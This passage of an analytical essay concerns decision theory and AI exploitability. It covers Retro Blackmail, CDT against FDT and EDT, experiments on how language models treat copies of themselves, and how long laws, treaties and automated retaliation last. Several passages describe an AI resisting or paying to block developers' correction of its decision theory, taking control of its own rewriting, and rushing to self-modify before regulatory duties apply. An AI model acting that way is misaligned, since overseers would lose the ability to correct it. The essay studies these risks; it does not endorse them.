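A recent decision can also count as an old commitment if, as in Retro Blackmail, it rests on a prediction based on the AI's original code. For example, if lawmakers renewed a measure every year because of such a prediction, each renewal would count as an old commitment.

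If lawmakers renew a measure for reasons unrelated to the AI, the renewal is blind, and it adds to the total loss but not to the excess loss.

Some reviewers may look only at whether the AI paid during the last term. Its payments under the old commitment can then cause the renewal, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to refuse to pay before the review. With the figures above, refusing in the final year costs an extra $0.5 million but saves up to $5 million if it prevents another five-year term.

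In the model, genuine reviews are another way for a predictive commitment to end. If they happen at an average rate of *v* per year and each one ends the commitment, the expected loss becomes *d*/(*r* + *h* + *v* − *g*). In the example with 10% growth and 5% discounting, the long-lived group's expected loss is finite again once *v* exceeds 0.036, or about one review every 28 years, provided the reviewers examine the AI as it is by then and not the code it started with.

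## Could someone keep making new demands from an old copy of the AI?

A stock of old commitments runs out only if nobody adds to it. People can add to it long after the AI has repaired itself if they base their threats on what the AI was like before the repair. Soares and Fallenstein devised the Retro Blackmail problem to show how.

The virus and the sums are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the order of events is different. The researcher first obtains the AI's original source code. The AI, which knows the situation, then has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and has to work out from the original code how the AI will use it.

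The AI can act before anyone has threatened it. Suppose it could install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. An AI that would install the patch is safe, because the researcher would see this in the original code and not use the virus.

A CDT agent declines the patch. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can change what the copy does. If the copy installs the patch, the researcher will do nothing, whatever the agent chooses. If the copy declines, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will lose $50 million less if it has also declined and can still pay. Declining is therefore never worse and may be better. The copy reasons the same way and declines, so the researcher releases the virus.

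Offering the patch earlier wouldn't help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would turn it down even before the researcher had obtained the code. The copy starts from the agent's original code, which no later choice by the agent can alter.

### Paying to stay exploitable

How much the agent would pay to avoid the patch depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the copy declining. It expects to lose $100*p* million without the patch and $150*p* million with it, so it would pay up to $50*p* million to avoid the patch. The $49 million mentioned earlier assumes that *p* is 1, and Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that this belief can be consistent. If the agent paid that sum and then paid the researcher as well, it would lose $149 million, almost as much as the crash would have cost it, while an FDT agent would have lost nothing.

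The value of 1 is consistent because an agent that is sure its copy will decline has a reason to decline, and so the copy declines. The opposite belief can also be consistent, because an agent that is sure its copy will install the patch expects no virus and loses nothing by installing the patch as well. But this holds only if the agent has no doubt. At a *p* of 1%, it would still pay up to $500,000 to avoid the patch.

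Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave an AI to correct its own decision theory. If developers noticed the flaw later and tried to fix it, the AI would have a financial reason to stop them.

### How the supply of threats could grow

Anyone who holds the original code can make a threat of this kind at any time, even twenty years after the cutoff.

Suppose the AI meets one such demand for $100 million every ten years on average. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, and the total has no limit unless the AI discounts the future. At a 5% discount rate, the expected total is $200 million. Now suppose the old code has a constant chance, at a rate of 0.2 per year, of becoming too poor a guide for anyone to act on. The expected total is then $50 million even without discounting. This rate limits the expected loss as the expiry rate did for a single commitment, so the losses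 last only if it is close to zero.

A blackmailer may not need the AI's old code, so they could still make demands even if every copy were deleted. Soares and Fallenstein's result covers every CDT agent that can rewrite itself, so someone who knows only that an AI began as a CDT agent could predict that it still pays in retro cases.

The other party doesn't need to make a threat, either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a game in which a predictor puts a loss of $1 in the box they expect the agent to choose and a gain of $3 in the other. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the two possible arrangements, at least one box has an expected value of $1 or more, so it plays, picks the box the predictor expected, and loses $1 every round. A repaired agent would decline to play against someone who predicts its choice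 from its new code, but it would keep playing against someone who predicts from the old code.

This game is harder to run than blackmail. The predictor profits only if it correctly predicts an arbitrary choice between boxes more than 75% of the time. An agent that chooses by a coin toss the predictor can't foresee gains $1 a round on average.

### Yudkowsky and Cohen on the $9.99 demand

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued online about whether any of this matters for a very capable AI. Cohen was more than 99% confident that a superintelligence with the right goals would turn out well even if it reasoned causally. He accepted that it would soon rewrite itself into something else and trusted the result.

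Yudkowsky answered with an Ultimatum Game over $10, in which a CDT agent makes an offer to an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT. The LDT agent predictably refuses any offer below $9.99, so the CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. When the CDT agent designs a successor, it assumes the LDT agent will refuse lower offers from the successor too, so it builds one that also offers $9.99. Yudkowsky called this weakness a stable property of the CDT agent's descendants.

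Cohen asked whether a freely self-modifying AI could make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky said it couldn't. He argued that an agent using logical decision theory (LDT) will have simulated the reasoning of an agent using causal decision theory (CDT), and will ignore the CDT agent's attempt to make itself unexploitable. The CDT agent, meanwhile, sees no way for its reasoning to influence that simulation. He allowed that developers might be able to use CDT without trouble in a limited AI that thinks only about nearby matters and can't freely modify itself.

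Cohen had three replies:

- What the repaired agent looks like depends on which adversaries it expects. If a future LDT agent would treat any kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind.
- "Descendant" has no clear meaning. It can't cover every agent created after the first causal reasoner, since some humans already reason causally. Nor would an LDT agent offer one cent to another LDT agent merely because its human creator had a causal reasoner for an ancestor.
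- The first AI of this power would make sure that nothing able to challenge it was ever built, so it would never meet the LDT agent.

### Does the other party look at the AI as it is now?

Cohen's first reply is right if the LDT agent responds to the successor it meets. A CDT agent can affect what its successor is like, so it would build one that insists on a fair split, and the LDT agent would see this and offer it. Yudkowsky is right if the LDT agent responds only to the original code, so their disagreement was about what the LDT agent bases its prediction on.

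An opponent has a reason to rely on the old code, because they can get $9.99 if they demonstrably ignore the repaired agent's present behavior and only $5 if they let it influence them. But someone who lives in the same world as the AI will find it hard to avoid learning how it behaves, and harder still to prove that this knowledge didn't influence the demand.

That doubt protects the repaired agent. Let *m* be the share of parties making a given demand who would check the current agent and back down if they saw that it refuses. If the agent can't tell them from the rest, it compares the loss from yielding, *D*, with the loss from refusing, which is at most (1 − *m*)*L*. With the blackmail figures, it refuses everyone once *m* exceeds one third. This is the excess-loss calculation with *m* in place of *s*, because a repaired agent counts only the parties it can causally deter.

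The $9.99 demand fails if the agent thinks there is even a small chance that the other party would look and back down. Compared with an even split, the agent loses $4.99 by yielding and $5 by refusing, so it refuses once *m* exceeds 0.2%. If it thinks one party in ten would look and back down, it refuses any demand above $9.50. If it thinks half would, the limit is $7.50. An opponent working from the old code can still exploit the agent, and can take more the surer the agent is that its opponent isn't looking.

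Below these thresholds, the outcome also depends on what the agent believes about its copy. Suppose a tenth of blackmailers look at the agent as it is now and the rest use the old code. If the agent is sure that the old-code blackmailers predicted refusal, it expects no threats from them. It then loses nothing by refusing and deters the others, so it refuses. If it is sure they predicted payment, it pays. The prediction is correct in both cases, and causal reasoning alone doesn't settle which outcome occurs.

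Concern for its reputation can also give the AI a reason to refuse, as a review of its past payments did. Suppose the AI pays one retro blackmailer, and others make the same threat because they hear about it. Refusing the first blackmailer costs an extra $50 million and each threat deterred saves $100 million, so a causal reasoner should refuse if doing so would prevent more than 0.5 later threats on average. A long series of new demands is therefore possible only if the payments stay secret or each blackmailer ignores what happened to earlier blackmailers. An AI is also harder to exploit this way if others can't establish how it originated.

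### Would an FDT agent face the same demand?

In Yudkowsky's example, the LDT agent demands $9.99 of the $10 because it expects CDT agents and their successors to yield. An FDT agent would hold out for a fair split, and the LDT agent would foresee this and gain nothing by demanding more. The commitment is predictive, so the whole $4.99 shortfall from a fair $5 share is excess loss.

If some of those who demand $9.99 are blind, meaning they would have demanded it of anyone, the excess loss shrinks, but slowly, because the demand is so large. If half were blind, an FDT agent would still refuse and would lose $2.50 on average, and the excess loss would be $2.49. An FDT agent would give in as well only if more than 99.8% were blind.

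The same test resolves most of Cohen's worry about descendants. Ancestry matters only because successors built by the repaired agent keep its exception for old predictions, as Arbital notes. An LDT agent built by a human has no such exception, even if its ancestors include a causal reasoner, so nobody gains by treating it as an easy target.

Yudkowsky similarly replied to Cohen that the repaired agent is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, that CDT agents tend to converge on. But Cohen was right that its behavior depends on the adversaries it expects, since a different guess about *m* can make a paying agent refuse.

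### Would the first powerful AI ever meet such an opponent?

Cohen thought his argument about the first AI was enough by itself, though he admitted that relying on it would concede much of Yudkowsky's point. On that argument, a repaired agent would be exploitable, but nobody would be around to exploit it.

However, the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail is a human with a virus, so the AI could suffer losses before any rival AI exists. An AI able to stop every rival could presumably also stop a virus. On Cohen's assumptions, the AI would therefore be vulnerable only from its creation until it became that powerful, and the size of its loss would depend on how long that took.

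Those assumptions require one AI to get far enough ahead to prevent all others. If several developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time, no AI has that opportunity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine language models from seven developers treat one another. With that many developers, it is risky to assume that the first very capable AI will be alone, although one could still pull far ahead later.

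### What an old copy of a language model reveals

In these thought experiments, someone can study the AI's original code to predict what it will do. A language model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can predict its decisions just by reading them. But someone who has the weights can run the model, make the same threat a thousand times and count how often it gives in.

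An exact copy requires more than the weights. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents built on language models are the same only if they share a base model, quantization (the numerical precision of the weights), the software directing them and instructions. A blackmailer who lacks the software and instructions has to guess them.

The risk also depends on whether the weights are in storage or on the open internet. Deleting a stored copy has ordinary causal effects, so even a CDT agent has a reason to want it deleted. If a copy has a 1% chance of leading to one $100 million demand, the agent should pay the copy's owner up to $1 million to destroy it. Once a developer has released weights openly, anyone may have kept a copy, so no payment can recover them all.

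Predicting a changed successor is harder than predicting the model itself. A CDT program that rewrites itself by calculation contains the reasoning that produces the new version, but a model's old weights don't contain the training data, scoring rules or later developer decisions that shape the next model. If the AI runs its own retraining, anyone who wants those details has to look at the effects of its self-modification, and a repaired agent resists threats that depend on those effects.

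An old copy of an AI can quickly become a poor guide to the current version. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Before training, it never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational. After 70 training steps, it agreed in 18 of 20. Someone who relied on a saved copy of the earlier version to predict the later version's answer would have been wrong nine times out of ten. This is an extreme test, because the training targeted the behavior the question asks about.

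A blackmailer's task is easier than this suggests, because they need to predict only whether the successor still pays in retro cases. In the original blackmail case, releasing the virus is worthwhile on average if the chance of payment exceeds 60%. For the $9.99 demand to beat an even split on average, a 50.05% chance is enough. Suppose each new version of the AI keeps its exception for old predictions with probability 0.9, and that once a version loses the exception, it and all later versions refuse. The chance of payment then falls below 60% after five versions. If the probability is 0.99, this takes 51 versions. A very risk-averse blackmailer would give up sooner.

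An AI that controls its own rewriting has a reason to preserve the exception exactly, which would keep that probability close to 1. Developers have no such reason, and a company that retrains its model can remove the exception even if the model would have kept it. Arbital's claim about inheritance covers agents that a repaired agent creates, not models that a company retrains. New demands could therefore continue indefinitely against an AI that controls its own rewriting, but they are much less likely to do so against one that people keep retraining.

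### Do language models reason causally?

All of this also requires the AI to be a causal reasoner when it takes over its own rewriting. Much of the evidence on language models compares CDT with evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An EDT agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself because its cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

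Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the common good, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the change.

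GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, which is how a CDT agent reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten cases, and never at higher similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also easy to mislead, responding even to similarity scores that were random noise. The experiment only tested how models treat a present co-player, so it can't show how they would treat a threat derived from an earlier version of themselves.

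More capable models seem to favor CDT less. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favorably. In a later analysis of models from many developers, the correlation between skill at decision theory and rejection of CDT was about 0.8. Nobody has established the cause, but one suggestion is training on text from forums that favor one-boxing.

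Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. Sixteen of them measured attitudes poorly. On 13 of the other 17, Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model was departing from both. One of the poor questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more causally. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which was scored as siding with CDT, although a model could easily say no for other reasons. The raw scores therefore overstate how often this model sides with CDT.

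A preference for EDT would help in Retro Blackmail, because an EDT agent offered the patch in advance would take it. Taking it is evidence that the copy does so too. But EDT has its own weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein show with a case called Evidential Blackmail. An AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is one and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if it received a letter asking for the money. The researcher sends the letter if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains all this.

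An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though it doesn't prevent one. It therefore gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100.2 million on average. CDT and FDT agents refuse, and lose $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal. A model that has moved from CDT toward EDT is thus safer from one kind of blackmailer but more vulnerable to another. The benchmark behind these results mostly doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT.

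Some recent models do name FDT when asked directly for their favorite theory. In the comparison that accompanied the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. But a model's stated favorite may not match its behavior. Another tester found that Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording and only one when told to set aside what most philosophers think.

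### Do these attitudes correct themselves?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, holds that decision-theoretic attitudes are not self-correcting. It lists as an open question how much later AIs' incentives will depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and of the people who made them. This fits the theory, in which a CDT agent gives something up to avoid the patch.

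The trend among more capable models doesn't count against this, because it compares models that developers trained separately. None of them started out favoring CDT and then rejected it after reflection. The trend is evidence about what current training produces, and different training could reverse it.

The Kimi experiment shows one way that could happen. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each problem and scored each run's choice against those of the other runs. In each pairing, both runs got 1 point if they cooperated and nothing if they defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8. Training rewards runs that beat the group average, so it favors defection, even though everyone does worse once all of them defect.

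Training on the game also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside it. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 moved from favoring only EDT to favoring only CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers thought it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on games this close to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they had no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents.

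If a developer's training did have this effect, further training could undo it for as long as people controlled the process. The danger would be an AI that took control of its own rewriting while it still reasoned causally, because it would then have a reason to keep the exception in every later version. If the AI instead followed functional decision theory (FDT) when it took control, an old copy would be of little use to a blackmailer, because the copy would predict that the AI would refuse.

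## How long do laws and treaties last?

An AI built in the next few years will start out in a world that already has many laws and treaties. These are pre-existing commitments, in which a legislature or a group of states has announced a response, such as a fine, and has set up officials and courts to carry it out. They don't become outdated with age as an old copy of an AI does. *Originalism as a Theory of Legal Change* (Sachs, 2010) describes a common assumption of legal systems, that the law stays the same until someone lawfully changes it. A statute passed hundreds of years ago can therefore still be good law today, unless lawmakers gave it an end date.

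### Whom do these commitments bind?

Today's AI laws bind people and companies. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for those who develop or use AI systems, and since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI itself isn't fined, and it loses something only if its developer restricts what it may do or has less money to spend on it. Treaties affect an AI even less directly, because they bind states, which then have to pass laws or give orders.

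In the excess-loss formula, the demand *D* is the cost of complying and the harm *L* is the penalty. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion would lose €20 million by giving up a banned practice, and could be fined up to €700 million for continuing it. If a fine of that size were certain, a policy of refusing to comply would save the company money only if more than 97% of such laws would never have passed against a company known to refuse.

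Few laws come near that figure, because most are written without regard to how any particular target would respond. A legislature sets a penalty for thousands of companies at once, and it would pass the same bill even if it knew one of them would refuse to comply. The state can also act without that company's cooperation, by seizing money or shutting down servers. And lawmakers who voted before an AI existed knew nothing about how that AI would decide.

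There are exceptions. Suppose a parliament wants to charge AI trading agents a yearly fee and cut off any agent that doesn't pay, though cutting them off would cost the country more than the fee brings in. Officials test the most widely used model, find that it pays, and recommend the law. They would have dropped the idea if the model had refused. This law is a predictive commitment, and if the officials tested the model before it rewrote itself, the model will go on paying after the rewrite.

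The example depends on one model doing much of the trading. Legislatures impose fines because they expect people in general to respond to them, and one company's refusal can't change that expectation. But if most of the parties a law applies to are copies of a single AI, they all refuse or comply together, and lawmakers who foresaw refusal might well have written a different law. Laws could therefore become more predictive as AI systems take over more of the activity the laws govern.

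### Constitutions, statutes and treaties

The best measurements are of national constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. It counts a system as over when another replaced it or the state formally suspended it. It estimates that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

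If the expiry rate is constant within each period, losing half in 18 years takes a rate of 3.9% a year, and falling from 50% to 19% over the next 32 years takes about 3.0%. A later I-CONnect post by Elkins, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), gives lower rates, which peak at 2.7% at age 15 and are down to 2% at age 50. Those rates are hard to reconcile with *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book the post announced, in which half of all constitutions last no more than nineteen years. Even if the peak rate applied every year, it would take almost 26 years for half to end.

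A new constitution can keep parts of the one it replaces. Across 92 features of the texts, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor. An AI disadvantaged by a clause can't count on escaping it when the constitution is replaced.

Ordinary statutes are harder to measure, because legislatures usually change them piece by piece. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark US laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed at least one provision of each. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, written in 2010, he reports that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then steadily falls. He used his model to forecast a 52% chance that the next two-year Congress would repeal some part of that year's health care law if Republicans won only the House, and a 69%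 chance of some repeal if they had full control of government two years later.

The 52% forecast corresponds to a constant rate of 37% a year. But Ragusa stresses that his estimates are driven by the law's size, which he guessed was 1,300 separate provisions. If each provision were equally likely to be repealed, and Congress repealed them one at a time, the rate for any given provision would be only 0.028% a year. The true figure is probably higher, because Congress often repeals provisions in batches. Still, a company or an AI affected by one provision gains nothing when Congress repeals a different one. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the health care law in 2013–2016, and the effort to repeal all of it failed in 2017.

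Congress does sometimes repeal entire policies. In 1989 it repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, a year after passing it (Econlib, *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*). Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead count 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) find that repeals spike when the majority party is united and has just regained power after a long time in the minority.

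Studies differ on whether compromise makes laws last longer. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, find that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Ragusa finds that laws passed when the parties share control of government are more durable, at least over a long enough period. The two results may be compatible, because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments and Ragusa studied repeals, and a compromise between rivals could be easy to amend but hard to repeal.

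Countries rarely leave treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member. In ten of the twelve five-year periods he studied, withdrawals were between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications made up to that point. The most common figure, 0.7%, gives an expiry rate of about 0.14% a year if withdrawals are spread evenly over the five years and nearly all earlier ratifications are still in force.

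This rate is probably too low for treaties in general, because Helfer left out treaties that expired and withdrawals from treaties without an exit clause. But some of the withdrawals he did count made little practical difference, because the country was moving to an updated version of the same treaty.

Withdrawals also cluster. In Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas report 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022. Half of the countries that withdrew later came back. On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international institutions. Only six are formal organizations of the kind the researchers count, but the United States had never left more than two of those in one year.

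The table applies the expiry-rate model to a demand of $1 million a year, treating each rate as if it lasted forever.

| What has to end | Expiry rate per year | Half-life | Expected cost, no discounting | Expected cost, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 health care law, any one of its provisions | 37% | 1.9 years | $2.7 million | $2.4 million |
| National constitution, using the rate for its first 18 years | 3.9% | 18 years | $26 million | $11 million |
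| National constitution, using the rate for ages 18 to 50 | 3.0% | 23 years | $33 million | $12 million |
| One country's membership of a multilateral treaty | 0.14% | 495 years | $714 million | $19 million |
| 2010 health care law, one particular provision | 0.028% | about 2,500 years | $3.5 billion | $20 million |

The half-lives in the last two rows are extrapolated from 60 years of treaties and a two-year forecast, so they shouldn't be taken literally. With discounting at 5%, this uncertainty hardly matters, because any commitment that lapses less often than about once in a thousand years costs close to the $20 million maximum. For an AI that doesn't discount, nearly all of the expected cost comes from centuries about which there is no evidence.

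Little of this cost is excess loss, because most laws are blind.

### Setting the expiry rate on purpose

Lawmakers can limit how long a law lasts with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. How much this shortens the law's life depends on how often they renew it. If a law comes up every *T* years and lawmakers renew it with probability *k*, its average expiry rate is −ln(*k*)/*T*. For a five-year law, a 50% chance of renewal gives a rate of 14% a year. A 90% chance gives 2.1%, which makes the law more durable than the typical constitution. A 99% chance gives 0.2%, so the sunset clause barely shortens the law's life.

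Treaties can have end dates too. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Some treaties let a country withdraw at any time, usually with advance notice, while others rule out withdrawal for a set number of years or allow it only at fixed intervals. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no member may leave on its own, although the presumption can be overturned.

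Entrenchment makes a law harder to change. A constitution may require a larger majority for amendments than for ordinary laws. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendments until 1838. Helfer gives a rare treaty example, the 1934 agreement under which the United States leases Guantanamo Bay from Cuba. As long as the United States keeps its naval station there, neither country can lawfully change or end the lease alone.

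Politics can entrench a law even when no clause makes it hard to amend. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that polarization has made many important American legal texts extremely hard to amend, including ordinary statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act. These statutes have a low expiry rate that nobody chose.

No legal clause can reduce the rate to zero, because governments sometimes ignore the rules. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although its charter has no exit clause, and rejoined soon afterward. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from being reelected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937.

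Making a constitution hard to amend may even shorten its life. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer, because leaders who can amend a constitution have less reason to discard it. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit ease of amendment for the survival of Norway's constitution, which was then 200 years old. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years. An AI might therefore face a rigid constitution for less time than a flexible one, but a particular clause would be more likely to be amended under the flexible one.

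### The EU postpones its AI rules

The EU revised its AI Act before the act's main duties had begun. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, now begin a year later than planned, on August 2, 2028. The revision repealed nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also added prohibitions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without consent.

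According to the regulation, lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Lawmakers therefore do consider whether the people they regulate will comply. But they were responding to companies and authorities that weren't ready, not to anyone's policy of refusing, so the delay isn't evidence that these duties are predictive commitments.

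Postponing a duty saves much less than repealing it. If a duty costs $1 million a year and would otherwise last as long as a typical constitution, a 16-month delay removes about 5% of its expected cost of $26 million. The saving becomes large only if lawmakers keep postponing the duty.

There may be reason to expect another delay to the EU's AI law. One cause of the first delay, member states' failure to name their authorities, remained in November 2026. That month, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing Politico, reported that sixteen member states had missed the August 2025 deadline and six still hadn't chosen an authority. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought itself time. On November 30, the president of the European Commission received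 a plan for speeding up the use of AI in industry. Its conditions include simpler regulation, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

Other developments suggest that the act is becoming established. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany has put its Federal Network Agency in charge of supervision. In August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, and by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The omnibus also set fixed dates that don't depend on when the missing standards arrive, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension.

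American states have also postponed AI laws. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the start of the state's 2024 AI Act by five months, before any of its duties applied. A law at this stage is easy to postpone because nobody relies on it yet.

Under the revised EU act, high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin will generally be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design afterward. If regulators treated self-modification as such a change, an AI that rewrote its decision procedure could take on duties it would otherwise have escaped. A causal reasoner would count those duties as a disadvantage of rewriting, and might hurry to finish before they begin.

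### Does an early revision predict a later one?

No study described here directly tests whether laws become harder to repeal as institutions come to depend on them, but the way repeal risk changes with age gives some evidence. Ragusa finds that the risk falls after the tenth year, but that could happen simply because the most fragile laws are repealed first, as Vaupel and Yashin showed. The rise before the tenth year is more informative. If each law's risk stayed constant, the average could only fall, so at least some laws must become more vulnerable in their first decade, perhaps because their opponents need that long to return to power.

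If the AI Act followed the same pattern, the risk of repeal would peak around 2034, six years after the last postponed duties begin. The comparison is loose because the EU makes laws differently from the US Congress, and one party can't take control of the EU in a single election.

An early revision is also evidence that a law is of a kind that gets revised often. Suppose half of all laws have a 20% yearly revision rate and the other half 2%. A law picked at random then has an 18% chance of being revised in any two-year period. If lawmakers revise it within its first two years, as the EU did with the AI Act, the chance that it is one of the frequently revised laws rises from 50% to 89%, and the chance of another revision in the next two years rises to 30%. These rates are invented, but an early revision makes another more likely whenever laws differ persistently in how often they need fixing.

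However, a law that is revised often won't necessarily expire sooner. The omnibus delayed some demands and added others, and flexible constitutions last longer partly because people can revise them. An AI that expected the AI Act to be revised again would have reason to expect the Act's demands to change, but not to stop.

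## What would an AI face from automated retaliation?

Some military systems are designed to carry out a response their builders chose in advance, with little or no further decision once the trigger occurs. They are meant to leave less room to reconsider than a law does, since legislators can repeal a law before it harms anyone and a government can decide not to enforce it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the attraction of automated retaliation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If carrying out a threat would be disastrous for both sides, the target may doubt that anyone would do it. The party making the threat can remove that doubt by visibly giving up the power to back down. The same year, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a doomsday machine that could kill everyone on Earth, with a computer that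 would set it off after detecting a certain number of nuclear explosions over the United States. The threat would be almost impossible to doubt, but Kahn thought the machine would be a bad deterrent because one malfunction would kill everyone and nobody could call it off.

### How much do people still decide?

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. It is designed to get a launch order through even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. A command rocket flies over the missile fields and broadcasts the order to the silos. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system still worked. By most accounts, Russia's leaders normally leave it off and would switch it on in a crisis.

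According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, the Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on, uses seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on home soil. If it finds them, it checks whether its links to the military's General Staff still work. If they do, and there are no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down. If the links are down, it passes the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

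Former officials disagree about that last step. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that the system would launch every missile automatically. Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on arms policy, said a year later that it was operational but not completely automatic. Two others said the Soviets had considered a fully automatic trigger and rejected it. Most later accounts describe a semi-automatic system. According to the journalist David Hoffman, three officers in the bunker would have to decide.

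In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The practice is publicly known, but the instructions are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice to the commander. A person therefore makes the whole decision, though perhaps years before anyone acts on it. Five new prime ministers took office between July 2016 and July 2024, so if each followed the custom, Britain replaced the letters five times in eight years.

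Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's warheads land, based on satellite and radar evidence. Russia's published nuclear policy lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. It is uncertain whether a leader would fire on such evidence. A human still makes the decision, but with only about 30 minutes' warning of a missile from another continent, and much less of one from a submarine close to shore.

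On September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence, but none came. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the satellite alarm. Yarynich argued that Perimeter reduced the danger of acting on such an alarm, because leaders who knew retaliation was assured would not have to respond immediately.

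For a repaired agent, it matters how much of the decision to retaliate is left to people. A fully automatic response set up before the AI modified itself is a pre-existing commitment. If officials instead decide during a crisis and know how the AI now behaves, its self-modification can affect their decision, so their response isn't a pre-existing commitment. Officers in a sealed bunker fall in between, because they can still choose but may have learned nothing about the AI since it modified itself.

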